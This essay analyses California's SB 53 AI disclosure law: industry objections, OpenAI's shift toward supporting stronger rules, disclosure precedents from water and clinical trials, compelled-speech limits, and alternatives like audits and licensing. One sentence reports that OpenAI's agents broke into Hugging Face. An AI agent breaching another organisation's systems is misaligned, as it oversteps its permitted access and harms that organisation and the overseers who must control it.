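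The legislature responded to the cost objection by exempting developers with lower revenue. The committee set the threshold at $100 million in July, and it later rose to $500 million. The trade groups then objected that the law ignored small developers with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Governor Gavin Newsom had made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, warning that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

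This is a fair objection to a size threshold, but a threshold based on risk would also be costly for small companies, because a developer would have to test its model to learn whether it had to report on its tests. The working group suggested using a computing power threshold only as a first filter. A law could then require a few cheap tests of models above that threshold, and a full report only if the results were worrying.

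The trade groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Some leeway seems reasonable for a missing contact address, but allowing 60 days for a missing risk report would have excused the delays with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI used to be among those who worried about small companies, and it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. That August its chief of global affairs sent Newsom a letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asking California to align its rules with national and international ones. Lehane wrote of compliance costs, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation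 without improving safety.

By July 2026 OpenAI was praising the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). On 21 August, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that the company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

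Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thinks such rules could create a "moat" around established firms. He argues that smaller developers would have to pay for teams, technology and review committees that OpenAI already has (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". But Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary.

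The argument that regulation protects large companies from competitors is stronger against these proposals than against publication, because monitoring every training run costs much more than writing up tests. The $500 million threshold would exempt most startups from both, as long as the legislature keeps it. OpenAI did not ask for fuller public reports, and its proposed amendments would add little to what the public can read about deliberate misuse because they concern what models do during development.

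OpenAI went somewhat further on 9 September, when it endorsed four other California bills awaiting Newsom's decision. According to Nair (2026), one would require independent risk assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors. These two bills are closer to what readers of a misuse report need, because auditors can check claims that the public can't.

### Fear of lawsuits and immature tests

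A duty to publish results could leave companies with fewer results to publish. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a problem that would cost the company $5 million in lost sales and lawsuits if it became public. If the company can keep the result secret, the test costs $200,000. If it must publish, the expected cost is

$200,000 + 0.3 × $5 million = $1.7 million,

and the company may prefer not to know. SB 53 leaves room for this, because companies decide in their own frameworks what to test.

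Other pressures encourage companies to test. After an attack, a court might hold a company's failure to run an obvious test against it. The working group expected disclosure combined with outside verification to reduce companies' liability, because companies could show that they had followed best practice. That is plausible for companies with good results but less so for others. A law can also require a minimum set of tests, so that companies cannot choose to run none. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies test less when they have to publish, although SB 53 now makes a before-and-after comparison possible.

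Other critics think the tests aren't ready. Commenters on the working group's draft report pointed to a lack of evaluation standards and an immature market for outside evaluators. The trade groups added that publishing a method shouldn't oblige a company to keep using it if a better one appears.

They also wanted the law to focus on marginal risk. NIST had also shifted its guidelines toward marginal risk after expert comments. SB 53 partly does this by excluding information available elsewhere.

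These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark or pass mark into law, because models outgrow benchmarks much faster than legislatures change laws. The same reasons are weaker against requiring developers to publish the number of participants, the human baseline and the margin of error for whatever test they ran.

### Drinking water and clinical trials

Compulsory reports can also become a formality if a few sentences are enough to comply, as is probably true under SB 53. Readers may then assume a model is safe because its report meets the legal requirements. Disclosure laws elsewhere have had mixed results.

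Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that requiring larger suppliers to mail the reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most customers can't switch to another water supplier, so embarrassment and complaints probably caused much of the reduction.

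The same pressure could work on AI companies, whose customers can switch. But a water report counts violations of legal limits that apply to every supplier, and laboratories know how to measure lead. AI developers set their own limits and choose their own tests. A developer could respond to bad publicity by picking an easier test, which would improve the report without making the model safer.

Compulsory publication has worked poorly for clinical trials. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% overall, including late reports. The regulator could have fined late sponsors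 thousands of dollars a day, but it had fined nobody.

AI companies would probably publish on time more often than clinical trial sponsors did. SB 53 covers only the few companies that train large enough models, and journalists notice within days when a major release has no report, whereas nobody was watching thousands of separate trials. Among trial sponsors, companies also complied more often than universities. The lesson about enforcement still applies. California had announced no fine under SB 53 by early December 2026, and a report that lacks detail is much harder to spot and punish than a missing one.

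### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can invoke it, as xAI has against AB 2013, California's training data law. Opponents did not raise this objection in the letters quoted in the two committee analyses of SB 53, but a company could still do so in court.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. Courts have applied the same lenient test to some other commercial disclosures, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

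Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 2024 worry supporters of AI disclosure. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably couldn't make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because the reports required them to give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about reports on how social media companies define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

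In the invented laboratory test, "the model scored 62% and experts averaged 60%" is a fact about a product, while "the remaining risk of biological misuse is acceptable" looks more like an opinion. California could argue that SB 53 only requires companies to summarise judgements they have already made, and that weapons are a less political subject than hate speech. A company could reply that the law also requires it to write a framework about risks it may consider imaginary.

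The objection therefore has more force against some parts of a report than others. A law limited to test results, methods and numbers of participants would probably be the safest in court. The company's reasons for releasing a model are harder to compel, although readers need them to judge whether the results mattered. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required companies to explain those reasons, but the final law doesn't. The First Amendment doesn't apply to the EU's rules, so a company may have to write the explanation for EU regulators anyway.

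### Four alternatives to publication

Critics of compulsory publication often prefer another way of holding companies to account. Each of the main alternatives can do something that publication can't.

| Alternative | Main advantage | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to government | Can include hazardous details | Little or nothing | Outsiders can't check the company or the officials |
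| Independent audit | Someone checks the hidden evidence | The auditor's conclusions, if published | Few qualified auditors, whom the company may choose and pay |
| Liability | Victims can get compensation | What comes out in court | Acts mostly after the harm |
| Licensing | Can stop a release | The decision, and perhaps the reasons | Needs an agreed standard of safety |

SB 53 moved towards confidential reporting as it went through the legislature. The July version required companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but under the September version only summaries would be shared, and only with state officials.

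The legislature also dropped independent audits. The July amendments would have required one every year starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing market time to grow. The committee compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams. Audits and publication work best together, because auditors can check figures that readers would otherwise have to trust, and readers can question an auditor who approves a weak test. To address a problem that auditors can also face, the committee's July draft would have required companies to disclose how much access outside testers had and any limits on what they could say publicly. The final law requires companies to disclose only the extent of the testers' involvement.

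Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even where no regulator has thought of the danger, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $50 million contributes to $1 billion of damage, victims can recover at most 5% of their losses from it, and the threat of a larger judgment doesn't deter it any further. Victims may also struggle to prove which of an attacker's tools made the difference. Published reports would help them prove it, which is one reason companies dislike publishing.

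SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, combined several of these approaches. It would have required audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

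Full licensing, as in the federal MONITOR Act, would go further by requiring approval before release. It is the only one of the four options designed to stop a dangerous model before anyone can misuse it, which matters most for model weights that can't be recalled after release. But immature measurement methods are a much bigger problem for licensing than for reporting. A developer can publish a score of 62% with a wide margin of error and let readers disagree, whereas a licensing office has to approve or reject the model.

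Publication is the cheapest of these measures to introduce, and it makes the others work better. It can't replace them when the evidence is hazardous to publish or the harm would be irreversible.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could establish. They could compare how many misuse tests companies ran before and after SB 53, ask smaller developers what a report cost them, or check whether attacks on a model increased after its developer described a weakness. People who oppose publication because they think it helps attackers should change their minds if attacks did not increase, and supporters should change theirs if companies turned out to be testing less.

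Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a disclosure law costs the industry $50 million a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of preventing an attack that would cause $20 billion in damage. The expected saving is $20 million a year, so a person who weighs only money would reject the law. Someone else might accept it because the attack would also kill people, or because its victims never agreed to the risk. Newsom and Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but Newsom wanted more evidence before imposing strict rules.

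The dispute over trade secrets is also partly about whether the state should have to justify each disclosure it requires or the company should have to justify each omission. In their letters, the trade groups took the first view, which treats test results as the company's property. SB 53's rule on redactions puts the burden on the company, in line with the view that people exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it.
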